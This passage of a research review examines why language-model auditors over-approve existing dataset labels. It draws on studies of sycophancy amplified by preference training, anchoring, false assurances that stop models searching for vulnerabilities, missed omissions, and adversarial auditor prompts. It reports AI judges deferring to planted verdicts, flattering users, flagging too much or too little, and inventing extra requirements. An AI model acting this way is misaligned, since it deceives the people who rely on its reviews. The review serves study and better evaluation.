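Δ = P(wrong) × Δ|wrong + P(correct) × Δ|correct

Here Δ is the overall change in the auditor's accuracy, P(wrong) is the share of earlier verdicts that are wrong, and Δ|wrong is the change in accuracy on those cases. The other two terms are the same quantities for correct verdicts. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the changes were +41.2 and −14.7 points. If p is the share of wrong verdicts, hiding them breaks even when

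41.2p = 14.7(1 − p), so p = 14.7 / 55.9 ≈ 26%.

Hiding the earlier verdicts makes the auditor more accurate when more than 26% of them are wrong, and less accurate when fewer are. The same calculation for Claude Haiku's reports gives a break-even point of 25%. About 27% of Claude Haiku's suggestions were wrong, close to that point, and deleting them left overall accuracy almost unchanged (63.2% before and 63.5% after). About 60% of GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were wrong, and deleting them raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5%. The formula predicts a rise of 18.6 points. The actual rise was probably smaller because the overall figures also include runs in which no agent suggested an origin.

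The 26% figure does not hold in every case. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the break-even point lies between about 5% and 57%, depending on the auditor and the agents. In the software setting, hiding the suggestions would be worthwhile even if nearly all of them were right. A team would need to measure both effects on its own data, using a sample of labels it already knows to be right or wrong.

If the auditor in the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 80 errors (8%) reacts to the labels as Qwen3-30B did to GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions, the formula gives 0.08 × 41.2 − 0.92 × 14.7. This is a loss of about 10 points, so hiding the labels looks like a mistake by this measure.

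The formula measures how often the auditor's own answer is right, which matters if that answer replaces the label. A team that only wants to find errors needs to know instead how often the auditor flags wrong labels (the error-detection rate) and correct labels (the false-rejection rate). In the table, a label counts as flagged whenever the auditor's answer differs from it, and the figures are based on how often the auditor departed from the agents' suggestions.

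| | Label shown | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's answers that are right | 65% | 55% |
| Wrong labels flagged (of 80) | about 4 | about 77 |
| Correct labels flagged (of 920) | about 38 | about 383 |
| Flag precision | 11% | 17% |
| Informedness (J) | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Neither version of this auditor should overwrite the labels, because 92% of them are already right. But hiding the label helps the auditor find far more of the errors. An auditor that sees the label raises about 42 flags, which contain hardly more errors than 42 labels picked at random. If the label is hidden, people would have to check about 460 flags, but they would find nearly all of the errors.

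These figures are only an illustration. Tracing a fault through a supply chain is hard, and a model that sorts film reviews would disagree with far fewer correct labels. The J of 0.55 may also be slightly too high, since several agents could each name a different suspect and the table counts all their suggestions as one label. Still, the example shows how the same procedure can make the answers less accurate while greatly improving the search for errors.

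### People follow suggestions too

People who review a model's labels also tend to agree with them more when they see them first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers mark which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations. The main test used 200 quotes about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw GPT-4's themes, the figure rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

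The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The assisted annotators did not work faster, although they may have spent extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* found a slight drop in agreement instead, but a test with two annotators is weak evidence of how common such a result is. Both tasks were also subjective. A higher rate of agreement shows that people adopted the suggestions, but not how many of the adopted labels were wrong.

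In a much larger comparison, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England, each read by two specialists. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, hiding the decision made no difference. Most of the agreement therefore did not depend on seeing the first decision, as was also true for GPT-4.1 on the compliance labels. However, screening centres chose whether to hide the decision, so other differences between them may have affected the result.

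Wrong advice from a computer seems to influence people more strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review doesn't compare these figures with accuracy without a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports both effects in a study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

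People also miss errors because the errors are hard to see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people a table of a company's emissions and a value "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. This task is almost the same as label verification, with people as the reviewers. Participants caught 82% of the values with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. People with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct values. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's suggestions, so it can't separate their influence from the difficulty of the task.

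Statistical offices met this problem decades before LLMs, when clerks turned census answers such as job descriptions into numerical codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) calls checking an existing label "dependent" verification and relabelling blind "independent" verification. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent checkers left half of the wrong codes unchanged. In samples from the 1965 census, these checkers removed 53% of the errors in a simple code for a person's place in the household, but only 34% of those in a three-digit code for industry.

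By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification, even though it was slower and more expensive. Some companies now work in a similar order with LLMs. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), Gao, Monroe and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo had annotators label short texts before they could see a model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements.

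## Why does a neutral request produce approval instead of checking?

A neutral prompt asks whether a label is right without hinting at the answer, yet most models lean towards approval when they can't tell. Shared mistakes explain part of this, including most of the wrong compliance labels that GPT-4.1 repeated. At least five other explanations could account for the rest, and they lead to different predictions.

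| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training on human preferences rewards agreement | Approval rises when the label seems to come from the user |
| Anchoring | The model moves towards any verdict it sees, including a negative one |
| Reassurance ends the search | The model misses errors that it can find when asked about them directly |
| Absence is hard to notice | The model misses errors that consist of something missing, even when it looks |
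| Most labels are right | Approval falls when the model learns that errors are common |

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested several LLMs in English, German and Polish for acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with statements whatever they believe. The models tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. This doesn't fit the even simpler explanation that models approve labels because they tend to say yes. If the bias towards "no" extends to label checks, "Is this label wrong?" would favour approval and "Is this label right?" would favour rejection.

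### Training on human preferences

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of response people pick, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. If people pick agreeable responses slightly too often, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model on those scores can turn the slight bias into a strong tendency to agree.

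Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name of the training method.) In the most common reward model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In an idealised version of the last step, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The number β describes how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and assume for simplicity that all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections another. The two formulas then give

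odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q / (1 − q))^β

where q is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the agreeing response. Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before training, and that people prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time after training. With β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a mild bias in the raters can become a large one in the model.

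If a model almost never agrees with a claim before training, training has little agreement to amplify. The effect should therefore be largest where the model was initially unsure, which is also where the judges in earlier experiments tended to approve.

Real reward models favour agreement only some of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's answer. For each question, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger samples made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

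An early study, which used tests written by language models, observed that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) later looked for a cause in the human comparisons of responses that Anthropic had collected to train models to be helpful. It described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful responses.

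In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

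More recent measurements suggest that people do prefer agreement, but only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

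The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People often preferred agreement when the user was right. That preference is reasonable, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding it may still teach a model to agree in general. Label checking could have the same problem, since most labels are right and should be approved.

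### Does it matter whose label it is?

If models approve labels to please the user, their approval should depend on who assigned the label and who will read the verdict. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested both factors on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a statement in favour of a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the statement.

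The models followed the wrong statement more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as the preference account predicts. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models are seeking the user's approval.

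Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that deference to users is largely part of a broader and mostly useful tendency to revise answers based on what the prompt contains. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a credible source much less often (27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5), even when the source was right.

Experiments on two smaller open models support this view. The researchers found the 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to deferring to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only statements from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

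A label described as "expert annotation" might therefore receive more approval than one described as the user's own guess. However, the researchers didn't test existing labels, so the result may not transfer. They found no consistent evidence that the same weights also make a model too positive about a user's work, and reviewing a label is arguably closer to judging a user's work than to answering a quiz question.

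### Anchoring

Anchoring doesn't depend on wanting to please a user. Kapetanovic and colleagues recount the classic demonstration in people, which used a wheel of fortune. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models in two ways. In the first, the model said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated the quantity. In the second, an irrelevant number came before the question, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large model that reasons before it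 answers, to 61% for the smallest model.

The stronger models were anchored more often by a comparison figure than by an irrelevant number. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 33% of the questions with a comparison figure and 5% of those with an irrelevant number. For DeepSeek-R1, the shares were 32% and 15%. These models seem to follow a number mostly when it could bear on the answer. An existing label could always bear on the answer, so the test with comparison figures is closer to the task of checking labels.

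Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the anchor acts in Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They ran a prompt once normally and once in a corrupted form. They then copied the model's internal state for one word at one layer from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the original answer. The anchoring words mattered only before the middle layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used similar methods to study sycophancy and found that a user's opinion changed the model's preferred answer in late layers.

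This may mean that anchoring and deference to a user work differently inside a model. The evidence is thin, though, because Huang and colleagues traced ten questions in one model and the two studies used different tasks.

Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with low earlier scores shows why anchoring is hard to identify in a review. Adding a note with an earlier score markedly changed the probabilities of GPT-4.1's own scores, but it made little further difference whether the earlier score was, say, 1 or 3 out of 5. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, and the note also said that the text was a revision. The implication that the text had failed before may have affected GPT-4.1's scores more than the number did. GPT-4.1 also had no information that the earlier scores were random, so giving them weight was not unreasonable.

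Anchoring also seems to depend on how confident the model is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and followed them when they were unsure, even if their own answers were accurate. Preference training should also have its largest effect when a model is unsure, so finding that a model approves labels when unsure does not distinguish anchoring from the effect of preference training.

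Anchoring can't explain all over-approval. The judges in Jain and colleagues' study received feedback that carried no verdict and still approved most of the invalid items. But in label verification the model always receives an earlier answer, and deleting a single clause from Arslan's fault reports made an auditor much more accurate.

### Reassurance ends the search

An existing label also implies that someone has already examined the item, which may lead the model to stop looking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested whether models check reassuring claims less carefully than alarming ones. The models looked for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, each of which came in a vulnerable version and a version that developers had patched. An analysis program generated notes on risky operations in the code, stating which safety checks protected them and which were missing, and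 Liu and Gao changed only these notes.

| Condition | What the notes contained |
|---|---|
| None | No notes |
| All, true | Every note from the analysis program |
| Relevant, true | Only notes about operations that the fix affected |
| Irrelevant, true | Only notes with warnings about other operations |
| False assurance | For the vulnerable version, a claim that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | For the patched version, a claim that the added check is missing |

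A careful reader could identify every false note from the code alone. According to one of these notes, line 12 made sure a number was not negative, but that line contained only the command "return -1".

The main comparison is between false and true notes about the same operations, so the model has notes to read in both cases. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms improved its accuracy, raising the share of patched functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, because the model examined the operation named in the alarm and found the check there.

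The full study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. True notes added only about two points when the model saw all of them.

Accuracy alone can hide this pattern. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to move when it reads a false alarm, and it loses little from a false assurance. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

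- Δ_as = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | relevant true notes), for vulnerable functions
- Δ_al = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | relevant true notes), for patched functions
- A = Δ_as − Δ_al

The asymmetry A is 0 if the model follows both kinds of false claim equally, and positive if it follows false assurances more. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction and tested it on seven new models. A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven.

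The models' written answers fit the idea that assurances stop models from looking for problems. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It typically responded to an alarm by going to the operation and quoting the code, but more often repeated an assurance as fact and went no further. One model, qwen-plus, disputed assurances more often than alarms (45% against 36%). False assurances did not reduce its accuracy on the first set of functions, but they lowered it by 11 points on a later set.

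A small preliminary experiment is consistent with this. Deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs of functions without notes and in 11 with them. When the notes were presented as a checklist to work through, it judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it labeled more functions safe after completing the list. A long list of criteria in a label-checking prompt might have the same effect, though Liu and Gao did not test that.

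### Could the model have found the error?

Models might accept false assurances because they don't check them, or because they check and can't detect the problem. To find out which, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes again in a separate request and told it to check each claim against the code.

| Kind of claim | False claims refuted | True claims refuted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 76% | 2% | 0.74 |
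| Alarm | 79% | 45% | 0.34 |

The model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms, and it was much better at telling true assurances from false ones. It had been able to expose most of the false assurances, so the gap in the main experiment came mainly from whether it checked.

Ability still seems to explain some of the gap. A function often had several false notes, and even one that the model fails to refute may be enough to mislead it. Among the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. The test also used only one model.

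### Noticing that something is missing

Refuting a false assurance may be harder than refuting a false alarm, because the model has to establish that a check doesn't exist rather than find one that does. In Liu and Gao's design, false assurances always involve missing checks, so the experiment can't fully separate a failure to look from difficulty establishing that a check is missing.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the difficulty is real. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct version and one that contained a single error. They created each error by removing a fact that came up in the consultation, or by adding or changing something. LLM judges read the consultation transcript and assessed each version. The researchers then counted how often a judge rated the faulty version below the correct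 one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

Across eight judge setups, the figure was 79–94% for added or altered content but only 50–63% for omissions. Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though the task was different.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. Models did poorly at identifying text removed from a document, but improved substantially when a marker showed where each gap was. The paper's explanation is that attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, can't easily represent something that isn't there.

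The judges of clinical notes were good at spotting invented content, even though this requires noticing that the transcript doesn't support it. They seem to have trouble mainly with absences that nobody has pointed out. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then asked whether each one was in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. The best of the eight setups that scored the whole note flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones. Naming the facts helped, but the method still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions.

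A model can tell from a label what to look for. To check "mentions a side effect", it can search the text for a side effect, and the evidence against POS on the film review is in the words "empty and unsatisfying". Missing information should therefore be a minor problem when an item has one label, and a larger one when an item can have several and the annotator left one out. Even when a model is told what to look for, its absence can be harder to spot than a contradiction, as it was for the models that compared legal claims with court decisions.

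### Most labels are right

Approval can also be the sensible answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, 92% are correct, so before anyone reads an item, the odds are 11.5 to 1 that its label is right. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading it:

odds that the label is wrong = (0.08 / 0.92) × (probability of the evidence if the label is wrong / probability of the evidence if it is right)

Rejection is the better bet only if the last ratio is above 11.5. If just 2% of labels are wrong, it has to be above 49.

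Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", 92% of them are correct, and the model's own reading of a sentence disagrees with the label. If the model reads 90% of sentences correctly and makes its mistakes independently of the annotator, it will disagree with 90% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. Disagreement is then 9 times as likely when the label is wrong, but right labels are 11.5 times as common as wrong ones, so the model should still approve the label. If it reads 95% correctly, the first ratio rises to 19 and it should reject the label. In this simple case, the model should overrule labels only if it is more accurate than the annotator, that is, above 92%.

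By this standard, the judges of code feedback were not lenient enough. Only 7.6% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge's flags would be right more often than wrong only if it were more than 12 times as likely to flag invalid feedback as valid feedback. The typical judge was about six times as likely.

Rare errors cause the same problem when models check references. *HALLMARK* calculates that if 2% of the references in a bibliography are fake, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags will be genuine. The model is therefore only about twice as likely to flag a fake reference as a genuine one. It would need to be 49 times as likely for half of its flags to be correct.

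But a team that asks for a check usually cares more about finding errors than about the share of correct verdicts. If missing an error is ten times as bad as flagging a correct label, the required ratio falls from 11.5 to 1.15, and rejection is often the better choice. A neutral prompt typically gives neither the error rate nor how bad each kind of mistake is, so the model lacks the information to set the threshold the team wants.

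It is less clear that models approve labels for this reason. The models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy, which supports the idea. But *BASIL* (2025), which compares changes in a model's beliefs with what Bayes' rule would justify, found that sycophancy made most of the untreated models significantly less accurate when they were already too ready to change their beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected far more code feedback than the other judges did. If all the judges were weighing the likelihood and consequences of an error, their estimates must have differed widely.

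Earlier steps in a review can also shift a model's threshold for flagging an error. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models on both correct and faulty solutions to distinguish a higher threshold from a poorer ability to spot errors. As its title states, earlier rounds of auditing and repair made the verifiers more lenient. A model might be inferring that the errors have probably been fixed, or it might just be following the earlier verdicts.

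### What "helpful assistant behaviour" leaves open

Several of these causes remain hard to separate. For example, anchoring and a reasonable trust in labels both move a model towards the label it sees. Telling the model that the labels were random would distinguish the two, because only an anchored model should still follow them. The slot-machine questions come closest to this test, and their small effect on the strongest models suggests that pure anchoring may have only a limited influence on those models.

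Training may also explain the failure to search. Liu and Gao suggest that assistants trained to agree with users may readily accept a statement that reduces their work. They also note that their prompts asked for a security audit, which may have made alarms seem more important than reassurances. Their experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

People often put over-approval down to "helpful assistant behaviour". OpenAI itself wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that attempting to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects". The phrase is accurate, but it covers several different things. A helpful assistant might agree with the person who asked, use the information in the prompt, avoid repeating work that someone has already done, or give the answer that is most likely to be right. Each of these leads to approval, and each calls for a different change to the prompt:

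- If the model is trying to please the user, the prompt should not present the label as the user's own.
- If the label itself pulls the answer, the prompt should leave it out.
- If reassurance stops the search, the prompt should ask about specific claims that the model can check.
- If the model is playing the odds, the prompt should state how common errors are and how much a missed one matters.

A model's difficulty noticing what is missing doesn't belong on this list, because it is a limit on ability that is unrelated to how helpful the model tries to be.

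## What does an adversarial auditor prompt tell the model to do?

An adversarial auditor prompt gives the model the role of a skeptical reviewer who looks for reasons why the label is wrong. It usually adds instructions about evidence and the form of the answer. The role and instructions guide the model on how hard to look, how far to trust the label and what counts as a fault, which a neutral prompt leaves open.

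### A neutral and an adversarial prompt for the same label

Both of these prompts are illustrations and don't come from a study. The neutral one could read:

> Here is a sentence from a film review with the label POS (positive). Is the label correct? Answer "yes" or "no".

An adversarial version could read:

> You are a skeptical auditor of a dataset of film reviews. POS means the writer's overall opinion of the film is favourable, and NEG means it is unfavourable. The sentence below has the label POS, which may be wrong. Make the strongest case you can that POS is wrong, then weigh that case against the whole sentence. Quote the words that decide the question, name the label that fits best, and give the probability that POS is wrong. If the case is weak, answer "no error found", which is as useful as finding an error.

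The sentence about the Communion wafer is mislabelled POS, so both prompts should lead the model to reject that label. With the neutral prompt, the correct answer is just "no". If the model answers "yes", the team can't tell whether it misread the sentence or accepted the label without checking it. With the adversarial prompt, the model should quote "empty and unsatisfying", name NEG and give a probability close to 100%. The sentence is so plainly negative that many models would probably reject POS with either prompt.

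Now take an invented sentence with a correct POS label: "The plot is thin and the jokes are old, but I left the cinema grinning." With the neutral prompt, the model should answer "yes". With the adversarial prompt, it first has to argue for NEG, and it can cite "thin" and "old" as evidence. It should then recognize that the sentence becomes positive after "but", quote "I left the cinema grinning", keep POS and give a low probability of error, perhaps 5%. If it gives its own argument for NEG too much weight, it will reject a correct label, which is overcorrection.

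### What each part is for

Most parts of the prompt correspond to a possible cause of over-approval, but two are there to prevent overcorrection.

| Part of the prompt | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Skeptical role | The model treats agreement as the helpful response |
| "The label may be wrong" | The model trusts the label because most labels are right |
| Strongest case against the label | Reassurance ends the search |
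| Label definitions | The model doesn't know what to look for, or misunderstands the label as the annotator did |
| Named alternative label | The existing label anchors the answer |
| Probability of error | The model doesn't know how much a missed error matters |
| Quotation of the deciding words | The model invents faults |
| Permission to report no error | The model feels bound to find something |

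These pairings are based on reasoning. There seems to be no published experiment that adds or removes all of these parts one at a time in a label check, so how much the skeptical role contributes by itself is unknown.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested two similar instructions separately in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could inspect the result, for example by querying a database the agent had changed. The researchers then added a note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the verdict in the note.

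| Extra instruction | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Earlier verdicts may be unreliable; do not defer to them | 5% | 12% |
| Cite specific evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |

The warning about earlier verdicts protected the judge from wrong notes much better than the demand for evidence did, but it also made the judge ignore more correct notes. Brown and colleagues caution that they wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other influences. The experiment also measures how well the judge resists someone else's verdict, which is different from how well it finds errors.

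One of their examples suggests that evidence helped so little because a model can quote the right words and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. An agent asked to identify five instruments in a museum called one a "huqin", but the museum's title for it was "erhu", which is a member of the huqin family. Without a note, the judge accepted this answer in two of three runs. With a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found the same fact in the same sources and rejected the answer in all three runs.

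Quotations still make a verdict easier for a person to check if the model has to provide one for either verdict. The judge prompt in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), which looks for breaches of ethical guidelines, requires a reason and the "exact single sentence or single phrase" behind each violation, but no quotation for an approval. That should discourage unfounded flags, but it also makes approving easier than flagging.

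People respond to that kind of difference in effort. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked an AI's value as wrong. They flagged fewer values than the other participants, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct values. Asking a model to name a better label when it rejects one might also make it reject fewer labels, though a model has no obvious reason to avoid typing one more word. In the illustration, the model has to name the best label even when it approves the existing one, so both answers take the same work.

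A team can also get an alternative label without asking for criticism. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of labelled examples that included the item under review with its existing label, then asked them to label that item again. If a model chose a different label, the method flagged the existing one and proposed the new one. On emotion labels, the more capable models copied existing labels far more often than they copied randomly chosen labels. Smaller models copied many of the random labels too, so the method depends on a model that can choose a label other than the one it is shown.

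Definitions tell the model what to look for and limit what it may object to, but a model can still add its own requirements. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the task called for three text-editing macros that were distinct and not empty. After reading a false note that the agent had failed, the judge confirmed that the macros met this requirement, but took off points because two of them were not "meaningful".

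A probability lets the team choose the rejection threshold after the check. If p is the probability that a label is wrong and a missed error is ten times as bad as a false flag, the expected loss is 10p for approving the label and 1 − p for flagging it, so flagging is better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. This works only if the model's probabilities are roughly accurate, and the museum example gives some reason to doubt that. The judge reported a confidence of 0.82 when it rightly accepted the answer and 0.92 when it wrongly rejected it.

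Permission to report no error matters because a reviewer can flag too much. In *PROBE* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether AI agents had violated policies and labelled 77% of 207 cases as violations, while human reviewers found violations in 20%. The judge missed four violations and raised 121 false flags, which gives an error-detection rate of about 90%, a false-rejection rate of about 73% and a J of 0.17. That J is slightly below the 0.21 of the typical judge of code feedback, which flagged too little. These figures don't show whether permission to report no violation would have helped.

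None of these instructions takes the existing label out of the prompt, so the model still reads it before answering.

### Permission, search and assertion

People use "adversarial" for instructions of very different strength:

- Permission to disagree: "The label may be wrong."
- A search for counter-evidence: "Look for reasons why the label is wrong."
- An assertion that an error exists: "The label is wrong. Explain why."

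Permission to reject a label is a weak instruction. Jain and colleagues gave their judges this permission, and most still approved too readily. Telling the model to search for errors requires more work from it, but still lets it decide whether the label is correct.

Telling the model "the label is wrong" gives it the verdict, and for most labels that verdict is false. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 80 errors, it would be false 920 times. A model that always accepted this verdict would flag all 1,000 labels and have a J of 0. For the sentence about leaving the cinema grinning, it would probably answer NEG and quote "thin" and "old". The statement "About 8% of the labels in this dataset are wrong" also prompts the model to look for errors, and it is true.

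Brown and colleagues compared asserting an error with asking for a check. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 records of failed tasks and a list of seven or nine error types, and asked which types each record contained. They then added a note to the prompt and counted how many previously unmarked types the model now marked as present.

| Note in the prompt | Unmarked error types now marked |
|---|---|
| An expert found that the record contains these errors | 46–65%, depending on the grammar |
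| An expert flagged these errors, and the model should verify them | 22–24% |
| An automated checker found the record "definitely" contains them | 62% |
| The same, with "likely" | 41% |
| The same, with "possibly" | 22% |

Assertions moved the model two to three times as far as requests to verify, and confident wording moved it further than hedged wording. Some of the extra marks may have been right, since the tasks had failed and the researchers had no answer key for the types of error. The request to verify also included a statement that an expert had flagged something, so even this milder note did more than ask the model to search.

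An instruction can imply that there is an error without stating it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* contrasts "verify this code meets security standards", which suggests a routine compliance check, with "identify security threats", which suggests that threats exist. Across eight models, the way the prompt framed the task or its consequences affected verdicts more than an earlier verdict did (33% against 24% on the paper's measure), again without making the models better at finding flaws. "Find the mistake in this label" also implies an error, so a team that wants a search can instead write "check whether there is a mistake".

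Asking for the strongest case against the label falls between asking the model to look for errors and telling it that the label is wrong. The model has to argue that the label is wrong, and that argument becomes part of the text it uses to reach a verdict, so the illustrative prompt includes a separate step for weighing the case. Scale, a company that supplies training data, had two models solve a problem and then debate any disagreement with each other or with the supplied answer. This caught more wrong answers than a single model did, but the share of correct answers wrongly flagged rose by an average of 29 percentage points.

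### Published auditor prompts

Published auditor prompts tend to be milder than the name suggests. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited 1,047 labels in MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. Their prompt casts the model as "a knowledgeable medical expert" and asks it to fact-check an answer that GPT-4 helped to produce, doing its own calculation if it can. The prompt adds that "you do not need to be critical for the sake of it" and tells the model to "only flag cases that are truly problematic".

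The prompt was this cautious because the audit was a low-effort first stage, meant to show whether the labels had enough errors to justify an investigation that would take up physicians' time. The model checked each label five times, and the researchers counted a label as a likely error only if at least four checks flagged it. For the second stage, they hid the label to prevent anchoring. That stage classed 27% of the labels as likely errors, so a less cautious first prompt might have been acceptable, but the researchers couldn't know this when they wrote the prompt.

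The prompt is also inconsistent about how far to trust the label. It calls the label a "GPT-generated ground truth answer", which implies both that it came from a fallible source and that it is correct. The stated source probably matters. When Brown and colleagues varied who had supposedly found the errors, a claim from an expert had about twice the effect of one from an earlier LLM judge (80% against 38% of the unmarked types). The auditor also saw the original calculation in full, which gave it specific steps to check but could also have made the label more convincing.

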